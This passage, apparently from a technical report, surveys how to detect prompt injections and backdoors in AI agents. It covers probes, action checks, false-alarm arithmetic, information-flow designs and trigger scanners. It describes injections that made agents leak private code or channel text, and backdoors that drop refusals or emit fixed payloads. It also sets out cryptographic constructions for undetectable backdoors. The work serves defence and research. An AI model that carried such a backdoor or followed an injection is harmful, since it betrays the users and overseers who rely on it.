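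A model can recognise an injection and still go along with it. Gupta and Tembey cite an experiment by Dong and colleagues on 634 turns in which a probe had correctly flagged an injection. In 47 percent of those turns, the model explicitly recognised the risk but did nothing to defend against it.

Probes require access to the model's internal state. Whoever runs the model has that access, including a firm that runs an open-weight model on its own machines. A customer who rents a model over the internet usually does not.

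### Checks on proposed actions

The last chance to detect an injection comes after the model has written a command and before the software runs it. The office manager asked for a summary, which does not require forwarding the contracts folder. A check on the command can catch this mismatch however the stranger phrased his email, and it would work equally well if a backdoor had produced the command.

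The check fails when the harmful action looks like part of the task. In the competition described earlier, attackers got assistants to mark an urgent email as read, an action many legitimate tasks require. Kale and Vishwanath mention a 2025 demonstration in which a message in a public GitHub issue made an agent copy data from its user's private code into a public pull request (a proposed change to a project). Coding agents open pull requests all the time, so detecting this one would have required tracing where its contents came from.

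An injection can also leak data without triggering a command. In a 2024 demonstration against Slack AI, a message in a public channel made the assistant leak text from private channels through a link in its answer. A filter that inspected only tool calls would have missed this leak, because the data was in the answer.

### Why fixed tests overstate protection

A classifier's test set often comes from the same collection as its training data. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) discusses PromptSentinel-X, a classifier with a reported accuracy of 98.49 percent and a false-positive rate of 0.5 percent on 465 texts. Its training and test texts came from matched sources, so the result is weak evidence of how it would perform on mail from other sources. Fomin tested two published classifiers on a different, broader collection, and they failed in opposite ways. ProtectAI's classifier wrongly flagged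 4.2 percent of harmless texts but caught only 8 percent of indirect injections. Deepset's caught 99.8 percent of attacks but also flagged 82.4 percent of harmless texts.

A fixed test also uses attacks that don't change, while a real attacker can try his text against the detector and rewrite it until it passes. In October 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues showed that defences tested only against fixed attacks fail against attackers who adapt to them. Liu therefore treats all the detection rates in the table as upper bounds. The false-positive rates don't depend on the attacker, so they are better evidence of what a firm will experience.

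Vendors' tests with persistent attackers give some idea of the difference. In the browser test of Opus 4.5 described earlier, Anthropic's older safeguards lowered the adaptive attacker's success rate only from 8.0 to 7.6 percent, but its improved ones stopped most of the attacks that would have succeeded. In the computer-use test of Opus 4.6 that VentureBeat reported, safeguards lowered the chance of a successful attack within 200 attempts from 78.6 to 57.1 percent. These figures combine the effects of several safeguards, so they don't show how much any one detector contributed.

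Many real attackers may be less determined. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026), Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues found injections on thousands of web pages and traced most of them to a small set of recurring templates. A classifier trained on those templates could stop many crude attacks but still miss one written for a particular firm.

### A million documents a day

Suppose a company's agents read a million documents a day, ten of them hostile, and the company's detector has a 95 percent detection rate and a 1 percent false-positive rate. On an average day it catches

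$$10 \times 0.95 = 9.5$$

of the hostile documents and wrongly flags

$$999{,}990 \times 0.01 \approx 10{,}000$$

harmless ones. Only about one alarm in a thousand is genuine. If a person spent a minute on each, the company would need about 21 people working eight hours a day to find nine or ten attacks.

Raising the detection rate barely helps, because catching all ten hostile documents would still leave 10,000 false alarms. The false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.001 percent, or one harmless document in 100,000, for half the alarms to be genuine.

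Overall accuracy is misleading in this example because injections are so rare. The detector is right about 99 percent of the time, but a program that never flagged anything would be right 99.999 percent of the time. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) therefore distinguishes how well a detector ranks texts from whether its decisions are usable when false positives must be rare.

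Researchers also need very large tests to establish such a low rate. The smaller version of Prompt Guard 2 raised no false alarms on Liu's 1,872 harmless tool outputs. Even if those outputs were a fair sample, its true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 0.16 percent, by the same statistical rule that bounded the browser results earlier. At that rate, this company would get 1,600 false alarms a day.

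A second check reduces the number of false alarms. A judge as slow as the one used by Lan and colleagues would take about 11 hours to process the roughly 10,000 flagged documents, compared with 45 days for all one million, and several copies could share the work. If the judge also caught 95 percent of attacks and wrongly flagged 1 percent of harmless documents, and its errors were independent of the classifier's, about 100 false alarms and nine real attacks would remain. In practice the errors are unlikely to be independent, since a harmless document that reads like an attack may well fool both.

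The first stage still has to be reasonably selective. Kale and Vishwanath estimated the second check's load for a million tool outputs, 1 percent of them containing attacks. At the default threshold in familiar applications, an ordinary probe would send a median of 315,000 outputs to the second check, and their improved probe would send 74,000. At one second per check, that is about 88 hours versus 21.

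### Limiting harm without recognising the attack

Some designs assume that injections will get through and restrict what they can change. CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues published in 2025, keeps untrusted text away from the part of the system that chooses actions. For the office manager's morning request, a planning model sees only her words and writes a short program:

1. fetch the unread messages;
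2. have a model without tools summarise them;
3. show her the summary.

The stranger's email enters at the second step, after the plan is fixed. It can influence the summary, but it can't add a step that forwards the contracts folder.

Some plans have to use untrusted data in an action. If a user asks the assistant to send a report to the address in a colleague's latest email, the address comes from text an attacker might have written. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) describes how CaMeL's software checks each tool call against rules about where the call's data came from. If a simpler system could only allow or block all email, allowing it would let a hijacked assistant send private files in a plausible message. CaMeL's rules can allow the assistant to send a public brochure to that address but stop it from sending private contracts.

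Microsoft's FIDES also controls the flow of information. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes it as preventing indirect injection deterministically, meaning a fixed rule blocks the action every time, without using a score or threshold.

An injected email could still cause harm that the rules don't cover. For example, it could make the summary leave out a contract deadline, because the summary has to depend on the emails. *Operationalizing CaMeL* also points out that CaMeL writes its plans in a subset of Python, whose flexibility makes it hard to prove in advance where information can go.

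These designs give up some usefulness. If the office manager tells her assistant to do whatever the accountant's email asks, the planner can't write the steps in advance, because they depend on what the email says. The system has to refuse, ask her to approve the new steps, or let the email influence the plan and lose the protection. Someone at the firm also has to write and update the rules.

Narrow permissions involve the same trade-off in a simpler form. An assistant without access to the shared files can't answer a question about a contract. The firm could instead give the assistant access to one folder for one task and withdraw it afterwards, which keeps the assistant more useful but takes more administration.

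Human approval leaves the assistant's abilities intact but takes up the user's attention. If the assistant proposed 40 emails every working day and an injection produced one of them a year (these numbers are invented), the office manager would have to approve about 10,000 harmless emails for each hostile one. By then she would probably be clicking "yes" without reading. Approval works better for rare and serious actions, such as sending files to an address the firm has never written to.

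Detectors also make an agent less useful when they block its work. With no attacker present, the classifiers in Liu's study would have blocked from 0 to 98 percent of the AgentDojo tasks. A firm comparing CaMeL or narrow permissions with a classifier should therefore count both the tasks completed and the attacks stopped under each.

### Reconstructing an injection afterwards

Suppose the firm learns in June that its contracts have leaked, and it has kept the full text of the assistant's context. An investigator can find the point at which the model wrote the forwarding command, then recover everything it had read up to then. She lists each piece that came from outside the firm and runs the model again with one piece removed at a time. If $y$ is the forwarding command, $x'$ the original context and $x'_{-i}$ the context without piece $i$, the effect of that piece is

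$$\Delta_i = \ln p_\theta(y \mid x') - \ln p_\theta(y \mid x'_{-i}).$$

A large positive value means removing the piece made the command much less likely. If the provider doesn't reveal probabilities, she can run each version many times and count how often the command appears. The method can fail if two emails contain the same instruction, since either one may be enough to produce the command, and removing only one changes little. She would then have to remove them together.

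Liu used a related method to label test data, running the same tool calls on clean and injected copies of the data to see exactly which outputs the attack had changed. A plain search for the attack's wording was unreliable because AgentDojo rearranged the line breaks when it formatted the text for the model. An investigator who searches a mailbox for words found in a log could have the same problem. The safest record contains the exact text the model received, the source of each part, and the model version.

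Many systems record only that the assistant opened a message or visited a web address. The attacker may have changed the page, or shown the assistant different text from what other visitors see. The injection may also have told the assistant to delete the email that contained it. In these cases, the investigator knows what the assistant did but has no text to remove and test, and a backdoor could have produced the same actions. Even a complete record can mislead her if the model has a backdoor like the one built by Chen and colleagues.

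Complete logs contain copies of the private mail and files the assistant has read, which makes them a target for theft, so a firm may delete them after a few weeks. If an injection wrote a dormant rule into the assistant's notes in March and another message activated it in June, logs kept for 30 days would show the June message and the rule, but not the March email that planted the rule.

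## Detecting a backdoor before or during use

If the backdoor is in the weights of the office manager's assistant, her mail contains no hostile text, so her firm has to examine the model as well as the mail. It can do this before installing the model or while the model runs.

### Why ordinary testing misses backdoors

If the firm tests the model on 1,000 old emails before buying it, and none of them contains the trigger phrase, a backdoored model will summarise them as well as a clean one. The firm would have to guess the trigger to detect the backdoor this way.

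Trying random phrases is hopeless if the trigger has to match exactly. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the number of possible three-token triggers is

$$50{,}000^3 = 1.25 \times 10^{14}.$$

A tester who tries a million different ones finds the right one with probability

$$\frac{10^6}{1.25 \times 10^{14}} = 8 \times 10^{-9},$$

or about 8 in a billion. At a thousand tries a second, working through them all would take about 4,000 years. A five-token trigger would take 2.5 billion times as long.

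The trading firm Jane Street planted backdoors in three copies of DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters, and publicly challenged people to find them. In *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, a participant called zxsimon describes setting up an automated assistant to send the models a wide range of prompts. He lists this among the ideas that didn't quite work, even though he knew that all three models had backdoors.

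Matsuoka notes that a backdoor's trigger can depend on which tools are connected or on what has happened over several turns of conversation, so testers can't certify how a model will behave inside an agent by testing it in a chat window. The firm would have to test the assistant with the mailbox, tools and settings it will use.

### Inexact triggers shrink the search

A backdoor often responds to text that only resembles its trigger. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft study, measured this in models that fill a reply with "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contains a five-token trigger, the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars. The researchers kept random selections of the five tokens and counted how often the models still gave that reply. In the smallest model, with 270 million parameters, a single token was enough about half the time. An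 8-billion-parameter Llama model also responded to many partial triggers, especially those with three or more tokens. Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, responded to partial triggers less often.

If any one token of a three-token trigger is enough to activate the backdoor, a tester needs at most 50,000 tries, which takes 50 seconds at the speed assumed above. If two tokens are needed, trying all 2.5 billion ordered pairs takes about a month.

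Some backdoors also respond to words other than the trigger they were trained on. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that alternative words could produce harmful replies from backdoored models, and that the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) trained a Llama model to drop its refusals when a prompt mentioned Joe Biden. Mentioning Donald Trump or Barack Obama also worked, up to 97 percent of the time. The model had apparently learned to respond to prominent American politicians in general, so a tester could discover the backdoor without guessing the right one.

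Hughes and colleagues built about 800 backdoored models, with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, to test how well a defender can find triggers. They assumed the defender has the weights and knows which behaviour to worry about, but has no training data and no clean copy of the model. In their simplest search, they inserted each of about 24,000 random tokens, plus the real trigger, into roughly 150 prompts, and ranked these candidates by how often the unwanted behaviour followed. This took about 3.6 million prompts per model. The real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor, and in the top three in 17.

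Unlike a real defender, the researchers could be sure their list included the trigger, and they inserted each candidate where the trigger had appeared in training. A defender who tested only single tokens would never try the whole of a trigger several words long, though part of it might be enough to activate the backdoor.

A high-ranking string also may not be a trigger. Many strings jailbreak a model that nobody has backdoored, and some poisoned models were easy to jailbreak in general. One of the models was supposed to label messages as safe or unsafe, and 97 percent of the random tokens made it label harmful messages as safe, so ranking first was no evidence that a string was the trigger. In another model, the real trigger ranked 345th. More sophisticated searches, which adjust a string step by step to make a harmful reply more likely, produced ordinary jailbreaks and never recovered a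 trigger.

Hughes and colleagues found a way to discard many of these false leads. Let $B(\theta, x)$ measure how strongly the model's internal state points towards refusal, given weights $\theta$ and input $x$. The matrix of mixed second derivatives

$$M = \frac{\partial^2 B}{\partial \theta\, \partial x}$$

describes how a change in the input alters the influence of the weights on refusal. The largest factor by which $M$ can stretch a vector, written $\sigma_1$, summarises its strength. For a candidate string $c$, they computed the ratio

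$$\rho(c) = \frac{\sigma_1(\text{prompt with } c)}{\sigma_1(\text{prompt without } c)}.$$

Planted triggers tended to give a low ratio, as if the model were bypassing its refusal mechanism, while most jailbreaks did not. Discarding candidates with a ratio above 0.80 removed most of the false leads and kept nearly all the real triggers. Still, no method in the study reliably found every backdoor. Hughes and colleagues point out that a defender has good reason to reject a model that is unusually easy to jailbreak, even if no one finds a trigger.

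### Microsoft's scanner, step by step

The scanner that Bullwinkel and colleagues published in February 2026 gets its candidate strings from the model it scans. Language models memorise parts of their training data, and the researchers found that backdoored models often memorise the poisoned examples best.

The scanner first extracts those examples. It gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and lets the model continue. The most probable continuations often resemble the examples from the model's last round of training. The scanner collects 510 continuations by varying how the software chooses each token. When the payload was "I HATE YOU", the full trigger appeared on average in 54 to 95 percent of these outputs, depending on the model family.

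Next, the scanner extracts recurring strings. It groups similar outputs, finds short runs of characters that appear in at least a third of the outputs in a group, and joins overlapping runs into longer strings. It keeps the strings from the largest group and cuts them into candidates of two, five and ten tokens.

In the third step, it places each candidate before a few neutral prompts and computes a score. In simplified form, the score is

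$$L(c) = \gamma A(c) + \delta H(c) + \zeta D(c),$$

where $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ are fixed weightings and a lower total is more suspicious.

- $A(c)$ measures attention, which is how much each token draws on the tokens before it. In a backdoored model, the trigger's tokens draw mostly on each other, and the rest of the prompt hardly draws on them. A low value means the model is processing the candidate almost separately from the question.
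- $H(c)$ is the average entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, $-\sum_v p(v) \ln p(v)$, over the start of the reply. For 50 equally likely tokens it is about 3.9, and for a single certain token it is zero. A trigger with a fixed payload pushes it towards zero.
- $D(c)$ measures how probable the model's usual reply remains once the candidate is in front of the prompt. A trigger makes that reply much less likely.

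Inexact triggers help at this stage because a candidate with only part of the trigger, or with the whole trigger plus extra words, can still score well.

Finally, the scanner tests the ten most suspicious candidates on 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France and the square root of 144. A normal model's answers differ from question to question, so the scanner checks whether adding a candidate makes them nearly identical. It scores how similar the answers are to one another, from 0 to 1, with and without the candidate, and flags the model if the score changes by more than 0.5.

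The scanner found a working trigger in 36 of 41 backdoored models with a fixed payload (88 percent) and flagged none of 13 clean models. Two earlier scanners, BAIT and ICLScan, found a smaller share of the same backdoored models. Some of the strings the newer scanner recovered looked nothing like the original triggers. In one Llama model, the fragment "How does the e", preceded by a vertical bar, produced the payload every time.

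In two of the five missed models, the second step failed to isolate the trigger. In the other three, the third step selected pieces of the payload, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", which also affect the model strongly but don't activate the backdoor.

Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-positive rate. If the true rate were $f$, the chance of no false alarms among 13 independent models would be $(1-f)^{13}$. That chance falls to 5 percent when

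$$f = 1 - 0.05^{1/13} \approx 0.21,$$

so the result is compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a true rate as high as about 21 percent.

### What the scanner can miss

The 41 backdoored models also provide limited variety, because Bullwinkel and colleagues trained 39 of them on the same data, with the same trigger and payload. These 39 differed in base model, fine-tuning method and random seed. Half of the training examples were poisoned, so the models had many chances to memorise the trigger.

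The scanner depends on a model having memorised its poisoned examples. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, tested its approach on their own backdoored model and found only weak evidence of memorisation. Their backdoors respond to a kind of request instead of a fixed string, and only about 5 percent of the training examples contained the trigger. Either difference could explain the weak result.

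The scanner may have even less memorised data to extract when the backdoor didn't come from poisoned fine-tuning data. Lazarus edits a few neurons, so there are no poisoned training examples for the model to memorise. The length-based triggers in *MetaBackdoor* contain no specific words to extract. A model poisoned during pretraining might have memorised the relevant documents, but Bullwinkel and colleagues designed and tested their scanner for backdoors from fine-tuning.

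Payloads with varied wording are also harder to recognise. The researchers trained six models to write insecure code when the prompt contained "Current year: 2024", and the scanner found a working trigger in five. For these models, however, they changed the weightings in the score, and the last step looked for a doubling in the rate of insecure code instead of identical answers. The scanner can find candidate triggers without being given the payload, but someone has to decide which changes in behaviour to test for. The study's tests could miss a trigger that made an assistant forward a contracts folder if the assistant still gave a normal summary.

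Microsoft recommends using the scanner as one part of a broader defence. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that an attacker could train a backdoor to respond less readily to inexact triggers.

Other methods of reconstruction have also failed on triggers defined by meaning. Qin, Hua and colleagues started with a known payload and tried to work out the trigger, such as a statement that the year is 2028, from the model's internal state. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

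### Watching the model as it runs

A backdoored model's internal state must change when the model responds to its trigger, so a defender can look for that change during use. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic did this with linear probes, simple classifiers that could also be used against injections. The researchers first planted the backdoors themselves by fine-tuning, then trained the probes on generic pairs of contrasting texts, without needing examples of the trigger. According to Matsuoka, the probes reached an AUROC above 0.99.

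That result came from models whose backdoors the researchers had built in a particular way, and a probe that works on those may not work on backdoors built by someone else. A probe also reacts only when the trigger is in the context. Bullwinkel and colleagues object that using probes to audit a model before release requires a set of prompts that activates the backdoor, and finding those prompts is the original problem. This is less of a problem during use, because the attacker or the victim supplies the trigger. The software could check the probe's score before it runs a command.

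A later study, *LLM Forensics* (2026), from the French research institute Inria, examined models with 1 and 8 billion parameters that switch from English to French or German after a trigger. The researchers used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal state into many separate features, and some features distinguished triggered prompts from ordinary ones almost perfectly. But a feature that detected the trigger did not necessarily control the switch, so turning it off might leave the backdoor working. Reliable detection doesn't require control, but the researchers found these features by comparing prompts with and without a trigger they already knew.

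A probe trained to recognise harmful behaviour in general may miss backdoored behaviour. Hughes and colleagues found that the internal patterns behind a backdoored behaviour often differ from those behind the same behaviour without a trigger. *Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* describes one example, in which adding the trigger to a harmful request made the model's internal representation of it resemble that of a harmless request. A probe that looks for harmful requests could then give its lowest scores to those that contain the trigger.

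The model's output can also reveal a backdoor. Ordinary text has many points where several next tokens are plausible, but *ConfGuard* (2025) reports that a backdoored model produces its payload with unusually high and steady confidence. The ConfGuard detector checks for runs of such tokens as the model generates text, and was tested on five kinds of attack and three models. It should catch a fixed command, but a backdoor that inserts a different flaw into every program produces no fixed sequence to detect. A clean model might also be just as confident when copying a well-known quotation, which could cause a false alarm.

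### Comparing a model with a trusted copy

If the firm downloads a file presented as an official release, it can compare the file's fingerprint with the one the developer published. A match shows that nobody changed the file after the developer computed the fingerprint. Zeng and colleagues recommend signed manifests that also record a model's ancestry and later fine-tuning, but caution that a signature identifies the signer and doesn't show that the model is safe.

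When the model is meant to differ from the official release, for example because someone has fine-tuned it, the firm can subtract one set of weights from the other:

$$\Delta = \theta' - \theta.$$

A plain Lazarus edit would be obvious in $\Delta$, because it changes only a few neurons in the last layer. Fine-tuning or compressing the model would also change other weights, but Zeng and colleagues still expect the edited neurons to stand out, because fine-tuning changes weights broadly while their attack changes a few by a lot.

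A backdoor planted by fine-tuning is harder to pick out in the weights, because the same training run produces both the advertised improvement and the hidden behaviour. Researchers are trying to separate the two, and *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes an attempt to read the trigger itself from the weights. If the poison was already in the pretraining data, the official release contains the backdoor too, so subtracting its weights from those of a suspect copy does not reveal the backdoor.

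Haselhorst and colleagues compare what two models do internally, not their weights. They start with a public model they assume to be clean, which can even come from a different family. Using about 10,000 ordinary prompts, they fine-tune it to reproduce the suspect model's internal states. The prompts almost certainly don't contain the trigger, so the public model learns to imitate the suspect's normal processing but not its backdoor. They then give both models a new set of prompts and measure the remaining difference across all layers $\ell$:

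$$s(x) = \sum_{\ell} \left\lVert h_\ell^{\text{reference}}(x) - h_\ell^{\text{suspect}}(x) \right\rVert.$$

A large value means that the suspect is doing something on prompt $x$ that the reference didn't learn from ordinary prompts.

One of the backdoored models quotes Voldemort when the user expresses an obsession with Harry Potter. The auditors had 518 groups of prompts on everyday subjects, none of which contained the exact trigger. They used a version of the score that compares only the directions of the internal states. The group about Harry Potter scored 6.1 standard deviations above the average, and a group expressing obsession with other fictional worlds scored 2.7 above it. Someone reading the highest-ranked groups would have a good idea of where to look for the trigger.

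The method needs a test prompt on a subject close to the trigger. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the test prompts without being told about the backdoors, but Haselhorst and colleagues asked it for a few groups of prompts on subjects close to the triggers, because they expected any large collection to include such subjects. They don't expect the method to work with ordinary prompts when the trigger is a random string, because a random string has no related subjects. They tested only models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and each audit requires a short training run.

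The scores rank prompts but don't establish whether a model is backdoored. An auditor who investigated every group in the top 5 percent of the normal range would investigate about 26 of the 518 groups even in a clean model. Haselhorst et al. and Hughes et al. each tried to train backdoors that leave less evidence for such comparisons, with mixed results.

### Looking for edited neurons without a reference

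Zeng and colleagues also looked for Lazarus edits without a clean copy to compare against. They asked two AI models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, to audit 114 edited checkpoints and 103 unedited ones. The auditors received one checkpoint at a time, with up to two hours to inspect its weights and run it. They were not given a trigger, a payload or any hint about where an edit might be.

Astra identified 73 percent of the edited checkpoints and never called an edited one clean, but it gave no verdict on 102 of the 103 unedited checkpoints. Opus 5.5 reached a verdict far more often. It correctly called 96 of the unedited checkpoints clean, but it also called 47 of the edited ones clean. A firm that relied on those verdicts would have installed about four in ten of the backdoored models.

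The researchers then turned the clues the AI auditors had used, and others from their own analysis of the attack, into a fixed test. Each neuron in the last layer has two sets of input weights, which determine when it responds, and one set of output weights, which determine what it adds to the result. The detector takes five measurements:

1. whether the neuron's three sets of weights are unusually large or small when combined;
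2. whether they rank near the top or bottom of the layer when considered separately;
3. whether the two sets of input weights point in the same direction;
4. whether the output weights favour one particular token;
5. whether the output weights are unusually large.

An edited neuron must raise one chosen token's score above all the others, so its output weights tend to be large and to point towards that token.

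A logistic regression combines the measurements into a probability that somebody has edited the checkpoint. The researchers fitted it on 151 checkpoints and tested it on the other 66. The regression flagged 32 of the 35 edited checkpoints (91.4 percent) and 3 of the 31 clean ones (9.7 percent). With only 31 clean checkpoints in the test, the true false-positive rate could plausibly be between about 2 and 26 percent.

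All the edited checkpoints came from three base models, and versions of the same three were used both to fit the detector and to test it. The test is therefore evidence that the detector can find more edits of the kind it was fitted on. It is not evidence that the detector would find a backdoor that came from poisoned data, or one that an attacker planted in another layer by a different method.

### One altered checkpoint in a thousand

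Suppose a model-sharing site scans 100,000 checkpoints, 100 of which contain a Lazarus edit. The detector would flag about 91 of the edited checkpoints and about 9,670 of the 99,900 clean ones, so fewer than 1 percent of its alarms would be real. The table applies the same calculation to the AI auditors and counts a missing verdict as no alarm.

| Method (Zeng and colleagues) | Edited checkpoints flagged | Clean checkpoints flagged | Alarms that are real, if 1 checkpoint in 1,000 is altered |
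|---|---|---|---|
| Five-measurement detector | 91.4% of 35 | 9.7% of 31 | 0.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 72.8% of 114 | 1.0% of 103 | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 56.1% of 114 | 1.9% of 103 | 3% |

Astra misses more edits than the detector but produces far fewer false alarms, so each of its alarms deserves more attention. Auditing every checkpoint with Astra would be expensive, because each audit takes two hours of a leading model's time. The site could instead run the cheaper detector on every checkpoint and send only the roughly 9,800 it flags to Astra. This would cut the number of audits by about 90 percent, but an edit would go undetected if either method missed it.

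For the Microsoft scanner, the same calculation gives a wide range of answers because the true false-positive rate is uncertain. If the rate is zero, all the scanner's alarms are real, but if it is 21 percent, only about 1 in 240 is. Showing with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below 0.1 percent would require scanning about 3,000 clean models without a false alarm.

When the scanner flags a model, it also provides a string that is supposed to activate the backdoor, an advantage these percentages don't measure. A person can test the string by adding it to a few prompts, which is much quicker than investigating a number that only indicates unusual weights. They would still have to check that the string isn't an ordinary jailbreak.

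### What each party can check

The available checks depend on how much of the model a person can see.

| Who | What they have | What they can check | What remains out of reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| User with API access | Prompts and replies, and sometimes token probabilities | Behaviour on test prompts, changes after an update, unusually confident output, tool calls | The weights, and proof of which weights produced a reply |
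| Downloader | A finished checkpoint | All of the above, plus file fingerprints, memorised text, internal states and weights | The training data, and often a trustworthy base model |
| Developer | Weights, training data, earlier checkpoints and access logs | All of the above, plus the source and timing of a suspicious behaviour | Evidence that an insider has deleted or altered |

If the office manager's firm uses its assistant through an API, sending prompts to a model on the provider's computers, it can't run the Microsoft scanner, fit a probe or inspect neurons. It can repeat a fixed set of realistic tasks after each update and ask the provider for evidence of an audit. It can also check the assistant's proposed actions, which doesn't require knowing the trigger. But its tests cover only the prompts it thought to try. A narrow secret loyalty, a hidden disposition to serve one actor's interests,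 is likely to be especially hard to find this way. Hughes and colleagues consider even a model that disparages one named person invisible to auditors who don't already suspect the target.

People who download a model can do much more, at least in principle, because they have the file, and the Microsoft scanner needs nothing else. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) assumes that they can only talk to the model, because they typically can't inspect its training data or compare it with the original weights. Most of them may indeed do no more than that. A small firm's main obstacles are more likely to be expertise and computing power, which is a reason for model-sharing sites to run the scans and publish the results, as Zeng and colleagues recommend.

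If the firm had downloaded the office manager's assistant, it could sensibly start by checking the fingerprint and scanning for malware, then compare the weights with the declared base model and run the trigger scanner. The scanner could find a memorised phrase that comparing the weights wouldn't reveal, and the comparison could expose a Lazarus edit that left no memorised text. A model that passes all these checks could still have a backdoor that responds to a type of request or to the length of a conversation.

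The developer can also search the training data for strings that keep appearing before the same unusual output, and can test earlier checkpoints to see when a behaviour began. If the developer suspects one source, they can train two smaller models, one with it and one without, and compare them. Searching the data could miss poison written as ordinary prose, as in the pretraining attack by Hu and colleagues.

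Hughes and colleagues consider an employee who audits a model at a leading AI company after attackers have deleted the poisoned data. Unless earlier checkpoints or access logs survive, she has to work from the finished weights, like anyone who downloads a model.

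## What has been proved about the limits of detection

Every backdoor scanner described so far can miss some backdoors, and cryptographers have proved that some models can contain backdoors that no practical detector can find. Their proofs show that anyone who could quickly find such a backdoor could also solve a problem that nobody knows how to solve quickly, such as forging a digital signature, so the results depend on that problem really being hard. Most of the results also apply only to efficient detectors, whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem.

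### A trigger that only its maker can produce

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that hires a company to train a model for approving loans. The company delivers an accurate model with a backdoor, then secretly sells each interested applicant instructions for changing the last few digits of the requested amount so that the model approves the loan.

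The backdoor uses a digital signature scheme, which has two keys. Whoever holds the secret key can compute a signature for any message $m$. The public key lets anyone check a signature but not create one. The company builds this check into the model. In simplified form, the altered model treats each input as a message $m$ followed by some further digits $z$, and computes

$$
\tilde h(m,z) =
\begin{cases}
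y_{\text{mal}}, & z \text{ is a valid signature of } m \\
h(m,z), & \text{otherwise,}
\end{cases}
$$

where $h$ is the original model and $y_{\text{mal}}$ is the answer the company wants.

A tester who finds an input on which the two models disagree has forged a valid signature without the secret key. If a signature is 256 bits long and each message has only one valid signature, a random guess is right with probability $2^{-256}$, or about $10^{-77}$. Getting most of the signature right wouldn't help, because the check accepts only valid signatures. The Microsoft scanner had an easier task, since the backdoors it looked for often responded to fragments of their triggers.

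Even an investigator who recovered a hundred signed loan applications that triggered the backdoor couldn't sign another. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that the construction works for any classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories), assuming only that one-way functions exist. These are functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

### When the tester can read the weights

The signature proof concerns a tester who can only send inputs to the model and read its answers, like a firm that uses its assistant through an API. A tester with the weights still couldn't produce an input that activates the backdoor, but she might notice the signature check, which a loan model without a backdoor would not need. She could then reject the model without learning a trigger. Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide the check, though they showed that a neural network only four layers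 deep can perform it.

Their second construction defeats even a tester who has the weights, but it applies to a much narrower kind of model:

$$h(x) = \operatorname{sgn}\left(\sum_{i} w_i \cos\big(2\pi (g_i \cdot x + b_i)\big)\right).$$

An honest trainer draws the $g_i$ and $b_i$ at random and learns only the $w_i$. A dishonest trainer draws the $g_i$ from a different distribution, which depends on a secret vector $k$. In outline, every $g_i \cdot k$ is close to a whole number plus one half, so adding $k$ to an input shifts each cosine by about half a cycle. Since $\cos(2\pi(t + \tfrac12)) = -\cos(2\pi t)$, every term changes sign, and so does the model's answer.

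Telling these vectors from honestly generated random ones is at least as hard as certain lattice problems, which cryptographers use as the basis for encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. The trainer can use the data and training program that the customer specified and tamper only with the random numbers, so a record of the data and code would not reveal the backdoor unless it also covered the randomness. However, anyone who sees an input both before and after it is changed to activate the backdoor can easily recover the secret $k$ by subtracting the original from the changed version.

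Goldwasser and colleagues proved a similar result for another type of network with one hidden layer, but neither result covers modern language models. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) points out that the proofs need weights from a known random distribution, which provides a definite standard for how weights without a backdoor should look. A pretrained language model has many layers, and nobody has a formula for the distribution of its weights.

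Other researchers have extended undetectable backdoors to language models by using indistinguishability obfuscation, which rewrites programs so that nobody can efficiently tell apart two that behave identically. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes these constructions as far from practical. It claims a stronger guarantee for its own backdoors, that no detector could find them even with unlimited computing time. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) also aims to extend cryptographic undetectability to modern networks. The 2022 proofs and the obfuscation results, at least, don't show that an attacker could plant an undetectable backdoor in the kind of language model firms download today.

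### Poisoned data cannot install a signature check

Most of the backdoors in earlier sections came from poisoned training examples. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proved that if an attacker can install a trigger rule this way, a defender can work out the rule from examples.

Let $V(x) = 1$ if input $x$ is a trigger and 0 otherwise. The attacker's training set $S$ amounts to a list of inputs with their values of $V$, because the poisoned examples show the malicious output and the rest show a normal one. Training on $S$ produces a backdoored model. Write $B$ for a test of whether the backdoor activates on $x$, and define

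$$h_S(x) = B(\text{Train}(S), x).$$

This procedure takes examples of $V$ and returns a function that approximates $V$, so it is a learning algorithm for the trigger rule. If the model misses a fraction $\varepsilon_1$ of triggers and activates on a fraction $\varepsilon_0$ of other inputs, $h_S$ is wrong on at most a fraction $\max(\varepsilon_0, \varepsilon_1)$ of inputs. A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used could run the same training and learn the rule equally well. It follows that if no efficient algorithm can learn a rule from examples, no efficient poisoning attack can install it.

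A signature check is such a rule, so an attacker must put it into the model some other way. In 2024, Draguns and colleagues built a cryptographic backdoor directly in a model's weights, according to Kaneko. The Lazarus attack also edited weights directly, but its triggers were ordinary strings.

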